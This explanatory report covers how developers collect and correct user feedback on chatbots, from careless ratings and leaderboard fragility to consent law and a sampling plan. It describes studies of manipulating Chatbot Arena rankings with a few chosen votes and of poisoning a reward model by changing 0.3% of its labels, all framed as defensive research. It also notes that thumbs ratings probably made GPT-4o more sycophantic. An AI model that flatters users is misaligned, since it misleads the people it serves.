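| 3 times | 67% | 0.27 |

Voluntary answers therefore give a worse estimate than required ones once A's supporters are more than 1.83 times as likely to respond. A gap that large is plausible, since listeners in the LaunchCast survey were about 2.5 times as likely to say they "very often" rated songs they loved as songs they felt neutral about.

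Required ratings do even better if the careless 30% click at random. They then put A at 43%, an error of only 3 percentage points, and voluntary ratings are less accurate once A's supporters are 1.13 times as likely to respond as other users. So the statistical case for requiring ratings is reasonable when careless clicks cancel out and nobody leaves to avoid the question, but poor when there is a default answer or when the people who leave have different opinions from those who stay.

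The sample of 200 also assumes that everyone the developer asks will respond. If 90% respond, the missing 10% can shift the result by at most 10 percentage points, whatever they think. If only 10% respond, the other 90% could shift it by up to 90 points. A developer with a limited budget would therefore usually do better to get answers from most of a small random sample than from a small fraction of a large one.

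### How few votes can change a ranking

Public rankings of AI models can be sensitive to unreliable answers. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, but it also gives curious visitors a reason to click any button just to see them. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores calculated from the votes.

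In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 57,000 of these votes on 64 models, replaced some with random ones, and tracked the ranks of three models. When 10% of the votes were random, one model fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed at 21st. The model that rose had fallen two places when 5% of the votes were random. The formula for random clicks would predict such erratic movement, because random votes pull the scores together and chance can reorder models that are already close. These three were also easy to move because together they appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons.

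Dishonest votes all favour the same model. When 10% of the votes deliberately favoured one of the three models, that model rose by at least four places, whichever of the three it was. Zhao, Rush and Goyal could not estimate how many real votes are careless or dishonest, so their results show how sensitive the ranking is to such votes but can't establish how wrong it is.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to put a different model first. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. Both removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and a loss to a weak opponent lowers a model's score more than a loss to a strong one.

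Huang, Shen and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most influential votes, so two careless visitors would almost never change the winner. They also applied the method to professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-ranked team. Careless voting can't affect basketball results, so much of the rankings' fragility must come from how close the leading competitors are.

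They found that the ranking on MT-Bench, where experts had judged the answers, was more stable. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements (2.7%) to change the top model. They suggest that the ranking was more stable because the judges were experts and the questions were carefully written. But it included only six models, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that a ranking of six may be stable mainly because the models are far apart in performance. The comparison therefore can't show whether the stability came from better judges or from larger gaps between the models.

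*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested the effect of reversing votes. Reversing three chosen votes in the Chatbot Arena data changed the top model. Reversing 30 chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, while 30 random changes had almost no effect. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where making 10% of the votes random meant replacing more than 5,000 of them.

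Reporting the margin of error makes a ranking harder to upset. One reversed vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 to put the lower model ahead by more than the margins of error. Across all their datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes under this stricter test. A site that called close models tied would therefore be much less vulnerable to a few bad votes.

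These experiments used a small part of the site's data. By May 2025 it had collected more than three million votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. Since April 2026 at the latest, Arena has required at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. It also releases some of its data so that outsiders can check the ranking. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on a model's win rate is about three percentage points. More votes reduce that margin but not the share of careless voters.

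The site has also added defences against dishonest voting. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers on bot detection, voting rate limits, logins and other measures that make an attack substantially more expensive. These defences do less to stop real people from voting without reading.

Deliberately false feedback can change a model as well as its ranking, especially if it concentrates on one subject. Peng and colleagues made their reward model far more likely to favour refusals by correcting only 0.3% of its training labels. False labels on a narrow subject could have a similar effect in the other direction.

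### Busy users and protesters

Silence can mislead a developer, much as clicking the default can. Suppose software sorts a company's emails into categories and lets employees correct them. If an employee leaves a wrong category unchanged, the developer may assume they agreed with it. In *SURF* (2020), Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan designed an algorithm to separate agreement from inattention, and to cope with employees who dislike automation and enter wrong corrections in protest.

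They started from the Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each person's reliability together. It begins with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority's choice. From that guess it estimates how often each person mistakes one category for another. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess:

P(label *l* is correct | answers) ∝ P(*l*) × ∏ P(person's answer | *l* is correct),

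where the product covers everyone who answered. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

SURF adds an estimate of how often each person is too busy to respond. If that probability is *ε*, the chance that the person leaves a label unchanged is

*ε* + (1 − *ε*) × P(they would choose that label if they looked).

Suppose an employee is right 90% of the time when choosing between two categories. If she checks every email, she leaves 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones unchanged, so an unchanged label is strong evidence that the label is correct. If she is too busy to check 80% of the emails, she leaves 98% of correct labels and 82% of wrong ones unchanged, so an unchanged label is only weak evidence. Each correction is still just as strong evidence of an error, because she makes corrections only when she checks.

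SURF infers that a user is busy when they keep accepting labels that the other evidence suggests are wrong. Lockhart and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with simulated users. In one test, the software and the users were each wrong a quarter of the time, five users saw each image, and users were busy 30% of the time. Majority voting gave the correct digit for 88% of images, Dawid–Skene for 92%, and SURF for 98.5%.

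SURF did badly when the users made many errors and the software made few. With 15 users who were never busy but were wrong three-quarters of the time, it recovered the correct label for only 58% of the digits. The software's own labels were 75% correct, so the developer would have done better to ignore the feedback. Lockhart and colleagues think the algorithm may have misjudged how busy the users were.

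Most of the users' answers in that test were wrong, but Dawid–Skene still recovered every digit because the simulated users made predictable mistakes. If someone regularly calls a 3 an 8, their answers still provide information once the algorithm has learned the pattern. Real protesters may be less consistent, and SURF doesn't model protest separately from other errors. The test supports treating silence as uncertain, but because its users were simulated, it doesn't show how well the algorithm would work in an office.

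### Signs of a careless answer

The simplest sign of a careless answer is speed. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about duration, required crowd workers to spend at least five seconds on each task. A minimum time catches people who couldn't have read the question, but it can also remove attentive answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are careless, and the minimum removes 160 of them along with 80 of the 800 attentive ones. The careless share falls from 20% to about 5%, but a third of the discarded answers are attentive.

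The honest answers that a minimum response time removes may differ from those it keeps. A user can see at a glance that a chatbot has replied in the wrong language, but needs longer to check a plausible legal argument. Removing quick ratings could therefore hide the most obvious failures. It also misses careless or resentful users who wait before clicking.

Repeated choices are stronger evidence of carelessness in some designs than in others. If a product randomizes which of two answers appears on the left, an attentive person with no position bias has about a one in 1,000 chance of preferring the left-hand answer ten times in a row. Such a streak is strong grounds for suspicion, although about 100 out of 100,000 attentive users would still produce one. Ten thumbs-ups in a row are much weaker evidence, because someone who likes 90% of answers has a 35% chance of giving them honestly.

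Shuffling also limits the damage from careless people. Suppose the default in the earlier example is always the left-hand answer. A gets 55% of the choices when it is on the left and 31% when it is on the right. The average is 43%, which correctly shows that most users prefer B. The 24-point gap shows that many people chose by position, but not which people did. Shuffling doesn't help with habits that depend on the answer itself, such as always picking the shorter one.

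A developer can instead show the same person the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves half the time, but so may an honest person who finds the answers equally good. In *Whose Gold?*, swapping the order reversed between 24.5% and 44.6% of AI judges' verdicts, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will be a more consistent check on human raters.

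### Questions with known answers

The best-known system for checking required answers is reCAPTCHA, which websites used to keep out automated programs. From 2007 until 2018, its original version made people type two distorted words before they could, for example, open an account. The words came from scanned books and newspapers. The system had the correct answer for one of them, called the control word, and used people's answers to identify the other.

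von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, explain how it used the answers. Two text-recognition programs first read each page, and any word on which they disagreed, or that wasn't in a dictionary, went to the public. The site showed it beside a control word, in random order. If a person typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their reading of the unknown word as a vote.

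Each person's reading counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 votes, so two people and one program that agreed were enough. If the first three people agreed with each other but with neither program, the system accepted their reading and began using the word as a control. If six people rejected a word before any reading had been accepted, the system discarded it as illegible.

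The method correctly transcribed 99.1% of 24,080 words from 50 old *New York Times* articles, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. That was about as accurate as professional transcribers. In the method's first year, people deciphered more than 440 million words.

People had to answer, and many presumably cared only about getting past the test, yet the results were excellent. One reason is that they couldn't easily tell which word the system would check, so they had to try to read both. Another is that careless answers seldom match, so agreement between two people is strong evidence that both read the word.

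Random clicks are harder to detect when people choose between two chatbot answers than random guesses were when people typed a control word. Two people who click at random will agree half the time, and a random click will pass a check with two options half the time. A random guess at a control word had less than a one in 100,000 chance of being right. A developer could require people to pass five two-option checks, which only 3% of random clickers would do. But if honest people get 2% of checks wrong, about one in ten of them would fail at least one of the five.

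When a developer asks users whether they prefer a warm reply or a brief one, there is no known answer to check their responses against. The developer can still include pairs in which one answer is plainly broken, or ask users to click a particular button. These checks show whether people are paying attention at that moment, but people may recognise them, pass them and click through the real questions without reading. That was harder in reCAPTCHA, where the check and the real question looked alike and required the same skill.

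People in English-speaking countries passed reCAPTCHA's check 97.1% to 97.4% of the time, while pass rates in other countries ranged from 92.6% to 96.9%. This difference mattered little for transcription, because a printed word is the same whoever reads it. If a company used a similar test to decide whose opinions of a chatbot to count, it would discard a larger share of the opinions of people who read English less easily, and they might well want different things from the chatbot.

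### Filters that remove honest opinions

When there is no known answer, developers often judge people by how well they agree with others. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* collected five answers to each task, estimated each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement, and filtered the answers until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, reached 0.6. An alpha of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering by agreement is sensible if most people should give similar answers. But after a developer removes people for disagreeing, high agreement among the rest is no longer independent evidence of quality.

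Careful people can disagree widely about open-ended writing. Zhao, Rush and Goyal gave four committed computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement on qualities such as reasoning and style, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. A filter requiring strong agreement would have flagged these students as careless.

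Removing the people who agree least with the majority could filter out honest people before careless ones. Suppose 100 people compare many pairs of answers, one detailed and one short. Fifty-six always prefer the detailed answer, 24 always prefer the short one, and 20 click at random. The detailed answers win 66% of the votes, close to the 70% they would get from attentive people alone. The random clickers agree with the majority about half the time, while the people who prefer short answers never do. If the developer removes the 24 people who agree least, they lose everyone who prefers short answers and keep all the random clickers. The detailed answers then win 87% of the votes, so the filter has made the estimate worse.

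Dawid–Skene can even reverse people's votes. If it treats the majority's preference for detailed answers as the truth, it will classify people who always choose short ones as reliably wrong, and count each of their votes as evidence for the detailed answer. Reversing votes is useful when someone has confused two email categories, but absurd when they are reporting their own taste.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models instead of their individual votes, since people who disagree about particular answers often agree on which models are better. They also suggest asking for a written reason, which could discourage careless votes. But a person with unusual needs may honestly rank the models differently, and busy people often typed nonsense when hospital alerts required a reason.

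For an overall estimate, a developer may not need to decide who was careless. Suppose the product shuffles the answers and occasionally includes a pair in which one answer is plainly broken. If 15% of users choose the broken answer, about 30% are probably clicking at random, since only half of the random clicks would land on it. The developer can then rearrange the original formula:

*p* = (*q* − *cd*) / (1 − *c*).

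With A's observed share at 43%, this gives (0.43 − 0.15)/0.7, or 40%, which is the correct figure in the earlier example. The correction doesn't exclude anyone for having an unusual opinion. However, it works only if people are as careless on the checks as on other questions, and it doesn't identify which individual choices are reliable for training a reward model.

Developers should keep each person's original answers, with an identifier for each rater. They can then check whether a filter removes people from some countries or with some tastes more than others. *Whose Gold?* found that two of the four datasets it considered no longer contained this information, so researchers couldn't use them to study how groups of raters differed. It also warns that a stable ranking of models doesn't show that the individual judgements behind it are reliable. Errors can cancel out in an average, but a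 reward model learns from each judgement separately.

Even a filter that caught every careless rating would bring back some of the selection bias that companies hoped to avoid by requiring ratings. If new users read each answer carefully while experienced users click through the prompt, removing the careless ratings leaves a sample made up mostly of new users. The developer then doesn't learn what experienced users think, even though they responded every time.

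## How can developers collect enough feedback without pressuring people?

Requiring an answer makes some people leave and others answer carelessly, so a developer who wants honest judgements has to rely on people who choose to give them. People can choose freely only if they know what the developer will collect and how it will use that data, and can decline without losing the service. A skip button lets them decline, but the developer also has to tell them that a rating may send it the whole conversation.

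### What European law requires

European law treats these conditions mainly as questions about personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, add that consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and that silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is also doubtful under that article if a company requires it for a service but doesn't need the data to provide that service. For example, a company's chatbot can answer a user's question without the company using that question to train a later model.

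Companies don't always need consent to use personal data, because consent is only one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Another, legitimate interests, lets a company use data for its own purposes unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh those purposes. People can object, but the company doesn't need their agreement first. An opt-out that would be invalid as consent may therefore be lawful on this ground, if the company can justify it.

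Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include making one option more prominent than another, and asking again after someone has chosen, especially with a pop-up. But the article excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, and it applies to services that publish users' content, such as marketplaces and social networks, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside it.

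Neither law specifically bans a compulsory star rating, because agreeing to the use of data is different from having to answer a question. A chatbot that required a rating after every answer but kept only anonymous totals would pressure people while using very little personal data. Another chatbot could offer an optional thumbs-up that sends the company a long conversation about the user's health. A user who clicks it without knowing what it sends hasn't made an informed choice.

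### What a rating can release

The second case is close to how the largest chatbots work. OpenAI explains its rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic explains the rules for Claude in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. For personal accounts, they come to this:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
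| Training on conversations | On unless the user turns it off | The user chooses, at sign-up or in a pop-up |
| If the user refuses | No training on new conversations, except in some special-access programmes | No training on new conversations, except those flagged for safety review |
| If the user then rates an answer | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation | Anthropic may keep the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it |
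| Private mode | No training on Temporary Chats | No training on Incognito chats |

If a woman who has turned training off asks ChatGPT about her divorce and clicks thumbs-up on the last answer, OpenAI can train on everything she wrote in the conversation. Anthropic has a similar rule, although the company removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*, the rule also covers its products for businesses, so an employee who rates one answer may allow training on text that belongs to the employer.

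A thumbs-down is hard to interpret without the conversation that led to it, so developers have a good reason to want the conversation too. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 eBay users for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, and many assumed that a complaint would include the exchange that led to it. One was displeased to learn that it would also include a record of the session, especially as it was unclear how far back the record went.

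ChatGPT's feedback form includes a note that OpenAI may train on the chat. A clearer design would let people choose whether to send only the rating, the rated answer or the whole conversation. OpenAI's Playground, a tool for programmers, has a similar option: users who give a thumbs-down can choose to share the conversation up to that point.

The current rule may also bias the ratings. People who know about it have a reason not to rate private conversations, so developers would get less feedback on answers about illness, money and relationships, where a bad answer can do a lot of harm.

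### How companies ask about training

In 2025, Anthropic began requiring users to choose whether it could train on their chats, but left them free to refuse. Previously, it had trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could keep using it whether they accepted or refused. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their new chats for five years instead of 30 days.

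The pop-up's design favoured accepting. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small training switch that was already on. Someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work therefore agreed to training.

The Decoder, a news site, concluded that the design clearly failed the GDPR's test for consent. This opinion is not a regulator's ruling, and it matters only if Anthropic relies on consent rather than legitimate interests as its legal basis. Either way, the number of people who accepted is poor evidence of what users wanted, just as clicks on a default answer are poor evidence of which answer is better.

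King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some offered no way to opt out, and some kept the data indefinitely. Users would have had trouble finding this out because the rules were scattered across several documents, at least six in OpenAI's case.

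### People who read the conversations

Users may know that a company trains on their chats without realising that people read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible answers. Contractors may see a whole conversation, and sometimes a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, such as where they live.

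The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI also warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. The contractors are instructed to escalate any personal information they find. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

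Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so their writers probably didn't expect a human reader. A person who works with the prompts also doubted that users knew people might read them. OpenAI's two help pages on training explain how to turn it off but don't mention human reviewers.

Paid reviewers can correct faults that users' ratings may encourage. The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, whereas OpenAI thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Review also saves users the time of rating answers, but they give up some privacy, and the reviewer has to guess what they wanted. A company could reduce the loss of privacy by asking users for permission to review a conversation and showing them what a reviewer would see.

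### Where design guides disagree

Published recommendations differ on how to collect enough feedback, but all of them allow people to ignore a request for it. SAP prefers to infer what it can from behaviour. It recommends explicit requests only when behaviour doesn't provide enough information, and only if they are optional, take little thought and don't distract people from their work. If users don't volunteer feedback, SAP suggests asking them towards the end of a task and letting them skip the request.

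SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, part of a catalogue of machine-learning engineering practices, also recommends asking for feedback at natural breaks. It adds incentives because people often ignore feedback buttons. It suggests acknowledging contributions, reporting what those contributions have achieved, turning feedback into a game in consumer apps, and giving professional recognition to users of expert tools.

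Google puts more weight on explaining how feedback will benefit the person who gives it. It warns that people who think their feedback helps only the developer may deliberately give bad answers. Its example is an app that suggests running routes. Telling a runner that the next route won't include hills shows what the feedback changed, which "Thanks for your feedback" doesn't do. The developer then has to deliver that change, and Google warns that people get frustrated if they expect it immediately and the model takes months to improve.

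These guides offer reasoned advice rather than experimental results. Google says its guidebook draws on dozens of internal studies, but it keeps the details private. Still, some incentives are clearly riskier than others. A badge for rating 50 answers rewards people even if they rate carelessly. A monthly message saying that users' corrections have fixed 300 translations gives them no reason to be careless, and may persuade some people that a careful correction is worth the trouble.

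Relying on behavioural data avoids interrupting people, but SAP says that tracking how they browse is likely to require their consent in advance. A company may need to ask for this consent only once. Google recommends showing people the data an app has collected and letting them edit it.

### A feedback form tested with eBay users

To see how companies put such advice into practice, Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. Nearly all of these invited complaints, but they asked for praise less often or in less detail. Some made users write a comment or pick a reason before they could submit anything.

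Most of the products didn't explain what would happen to the feedback. Where Frik and colleagues did find a notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, too late to inform the choice. In some products, the software had already sent the vote by then.

The researchers also asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess 12 of the products. They used the results to design a feedback form, which they tested with the 13 eBay users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear below the AI's output, under a label inviting feedback. Clicking one opens a form with a text box and, for complaints, eight preset reasons. Everything on the form is optional, so the user can send the vote alone. The user then sees a thank-you message and has a few seconds to withdraw the feedback.

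In a study by Frik and colleagues, people found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons easy to use for unhelpful answers, and mostly preferred them to a five-star scale. But when asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some passed over the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. A company that counts only thumbs-downs could miss some of its worst failures. The researchers recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" link.

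The wording of the reasons affected what people could report. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous and didn't think of bullying or harassment. Those who chose "stereotyping or bias" also ticked "offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues suggest merging such options, which makes the form easier to use but gives the company less detail about each kind of harm.

Participants disagreed about whether the form should require more. A couple liked being able to skip the details. Several others wondered what eBay would gain from a form with no required fields, and one said that the word "optional" gives people an excuse to skip the details. The researchers kept the details optional because someone who thinks they are required may close the form without sending the vote. In their guidelines, they also tell product teams not to require feedback before people can use a feature.

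The interviews are better evidence of what confuses people than of how they will behave. Participants received $50 and clicked through a mock-up while imagining a problem, so the interviews can't show whether the form would attract more ratings, or more honest ones, in a live product. eBay paid for the research and employs two of its four authors, but the other two ran the interviews. The company plans to base a new feedback form on the design, and could test it properly by randomly giving some users the old form.

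### Getting more from behaviour by changing the interface

A developer may be able to collect more behavioural data by making a useful action easier, without asking users for anything. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, tested this with a mock film-streaming website. They paid 578 crowd workers to twice choose a film they would like to watch, and analysed results from 444 of them.

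One version of the site showed a film's details when people clicked a button, and the other showed them when people moved the mouse over the poster. Schnabel and colleagues counted a click on the button, or a hover of at least two seconds, as a sign of interest.

| Signs of interest per session | Click for details | Hover for details |
|---|---|---|
| Poster only | 3.34 | 4.93 |
| Poster with title, year, genre and rating | 3.59 | 4.89 |

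Hovering produced 48% more signs of interest with posters alone and 36% more with the extra text. The paper gives the increases as 32% and 27% because it divides the difference by the larger number. People took no longer to choose a film, and they preferred hovering because it felt easier.

The extra signals would be useless if they came from aimless mouse movements, so the researchers had people rate some of the films afterwards on a seven-point scale. People gave higher ratings to films they had clicked on or hovered over for a long time than to films they had barely touched, and this pattern was much the same in both versions. The extra signals therefore seem to have been about as informative as the others. However, the researchers didn't train a recommender on the data, so they didn't show that recommendations would improve. They also excluded anyone who gave a low rating to the film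 they had chosen, which removed some of the people whose behaviour was a poor guide to their taste.

The experiment also shows that collecting data can conflict with serving users. When hovering over a poster showed the film's details, hiding the text under the posters raised the number of hovers longer than half a second from 8.55 to 11.09 per session, probably because people had to check more films to find out what they were. Stronger signs of interest didn't rise significantly, and people preferred having the text, so a developer who only maximised hovers would have made the site worse.

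Developers can add features that people would want even if the company recorded nothing. Schnabel and colleagues cite earlier work on one such feature, a shortlist where people could keep films they were considering. It made people more satisfied and doubled the amount of feedback in the sessions where it appeared. A chatbot could offer a "make this shorter" button, which would save the user some typing and show the developer that the answer was too long. The company would still have to tell people that it records these actions.

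### A plan for asking a few people

Developers can't learn everything from users' behaviour, so they will sometimes have to ask. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant with 100,000 sessions a week and wants to know how often people get what they need.

Each session has a 2% chance of being selected for a feedback request. The software makes the selection at the start so that how well the session goes can't affect who is invited. In a selected session, when the user reaches a natural stopping point, such as accepting a finished change, a small panel appears with the question "Did you get what you needed?" The "yes", "no" and "skip" buttons are the same size, and a line of text explains what the company will store. If the user skips, the panel closes and they aren't asked again for several months.

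A feedback request shown at a stopping point misses people who give up halfway, and they may be the least satisfied. The software can ask them about the session on their next visit. It should also record every request that users skip or ignore, and every person it never asks. Without those records, the company can't calculate a response rate.

Suppose the software reaches everyone it selected in one week, and short and long sessions give these results:

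| | Short sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 1,200 | 800 |
| Answers | 120 (10%) | 240 (30%) |
| "Yes" answers | 108 (90%) | 144 (60%) |

Of the 360 answers, 252 are "yes", or 70%. But people in long sessions were three times as likely to answer, and they were also less satisfied. To correct for this, the company divides each answer by the estimated chance that such a person would respond:

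share satisfied = Σ(*y* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*),

where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and *p* is the response rate for that kind of session. Each answer from a short session counts as 10, and each answer from a long one as about 3.3. The "yes" answers then add up to 1,560 out of 2,000, or 78%. The margin of error due to chance is about four percentage points either way.

#### Comparing people who answered with people who skipped

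The company also has behavioural data on the 1,640 people who didn't answer. Suppose that in long sessions, 35% of those who answered made the same request again within a day, compared with 20% of those who didn't. This suggests that the people who didn't answer were better served.

When the company estimates how likely each person is to respond, it can include whether they repeated a request. In long sessions, about 43% of the people who repeated a request answered the question, compared with 26% of the others. If 21 of the 84 repeaters who answered said "yes" and 123 of the 156 others who answered did too, the new weights raise the estimate for long sessions from 60% to 66% and the overall estimate from 78% to 80%.

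Checking the answers against later outcomes takes longer. Suppose about 13% of sessions produce code in which someone finds a bug within a month. With 252 "yes" answers and 108 "no" answers, the bug rates of the two groups would have to differ by roughly eight percentage points for the company to be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. With ten weeks of answers, a difference of between two and three points would be enough. If sessions with a "yes" turn out to have bugs just as often as those with a "no", the answers may still measure how people felt about the help, but the company shouldn't use them to judge the code.

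The company can also check whether the question itself annoys people. Because the software chose sessions at random, the company can compare how many invited and uninvited users come back. If 60% of users normally return within a week, a fall of more than about two percentage points among the 2,000 invited would be unlikely to happen by chance. The company should then change the question or ask fewer people.

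#### What the plan costs

If skipping takes two seconds and answering takes ten, the invitations take up just under two hours of people's time a week. Requiring a ten-second answer in every session would take up about 278 hours. The company also has to pay for the software and the analysis. It has to keep session records long enough to compare them with later outcomes, which creates a privacy risk.

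Sending so few invitations also yields little data. If a language accounts for 2% of sessions, the company will send about 40 invitations to its speakers and receive perhaps seven answers. It could instead send invitations in 20% of those sessions, get about 70 answers, and give each one a tenth of the weight when estimating overall satisfaction. Speakers of that language would then see the question ten times as often as everyone else, so the company should do this only when it has reason to think they get worse service.

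A few hundred answers a week are enough to track satisfaction but not to train a large reward model. At this rate, collecting the million examples that Meta used for its hearts model would take more than 50 years. The company would still have to train mainly on behaviour and volunteered ratings, and use the invited answers to check whether those signals are misleading.

#### What weighting can't correct

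The weights work only if satisfied and dissatisfied people with similar sessions are equally likely to answer. If dissatisfied people were twice as likely to answer, in both short and long sessions, the true figure would be about 87%, not the 78% that the company calculated from session length. If satisfied people were twice as likely to answer, it would be about 66%. This uncertainty is much larger than the four-point margin due to chance. The company can reduce it only by getting more of the invited people to answer, which is a reason to keep the question short and to tell people what earlier answers have changed.

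Weighting also can't correct for bugs that users didn't notice, which only the later check can reveal. The plan can't reach people who have stopped using the assistant, because they have no sessions in which the software could invite them.
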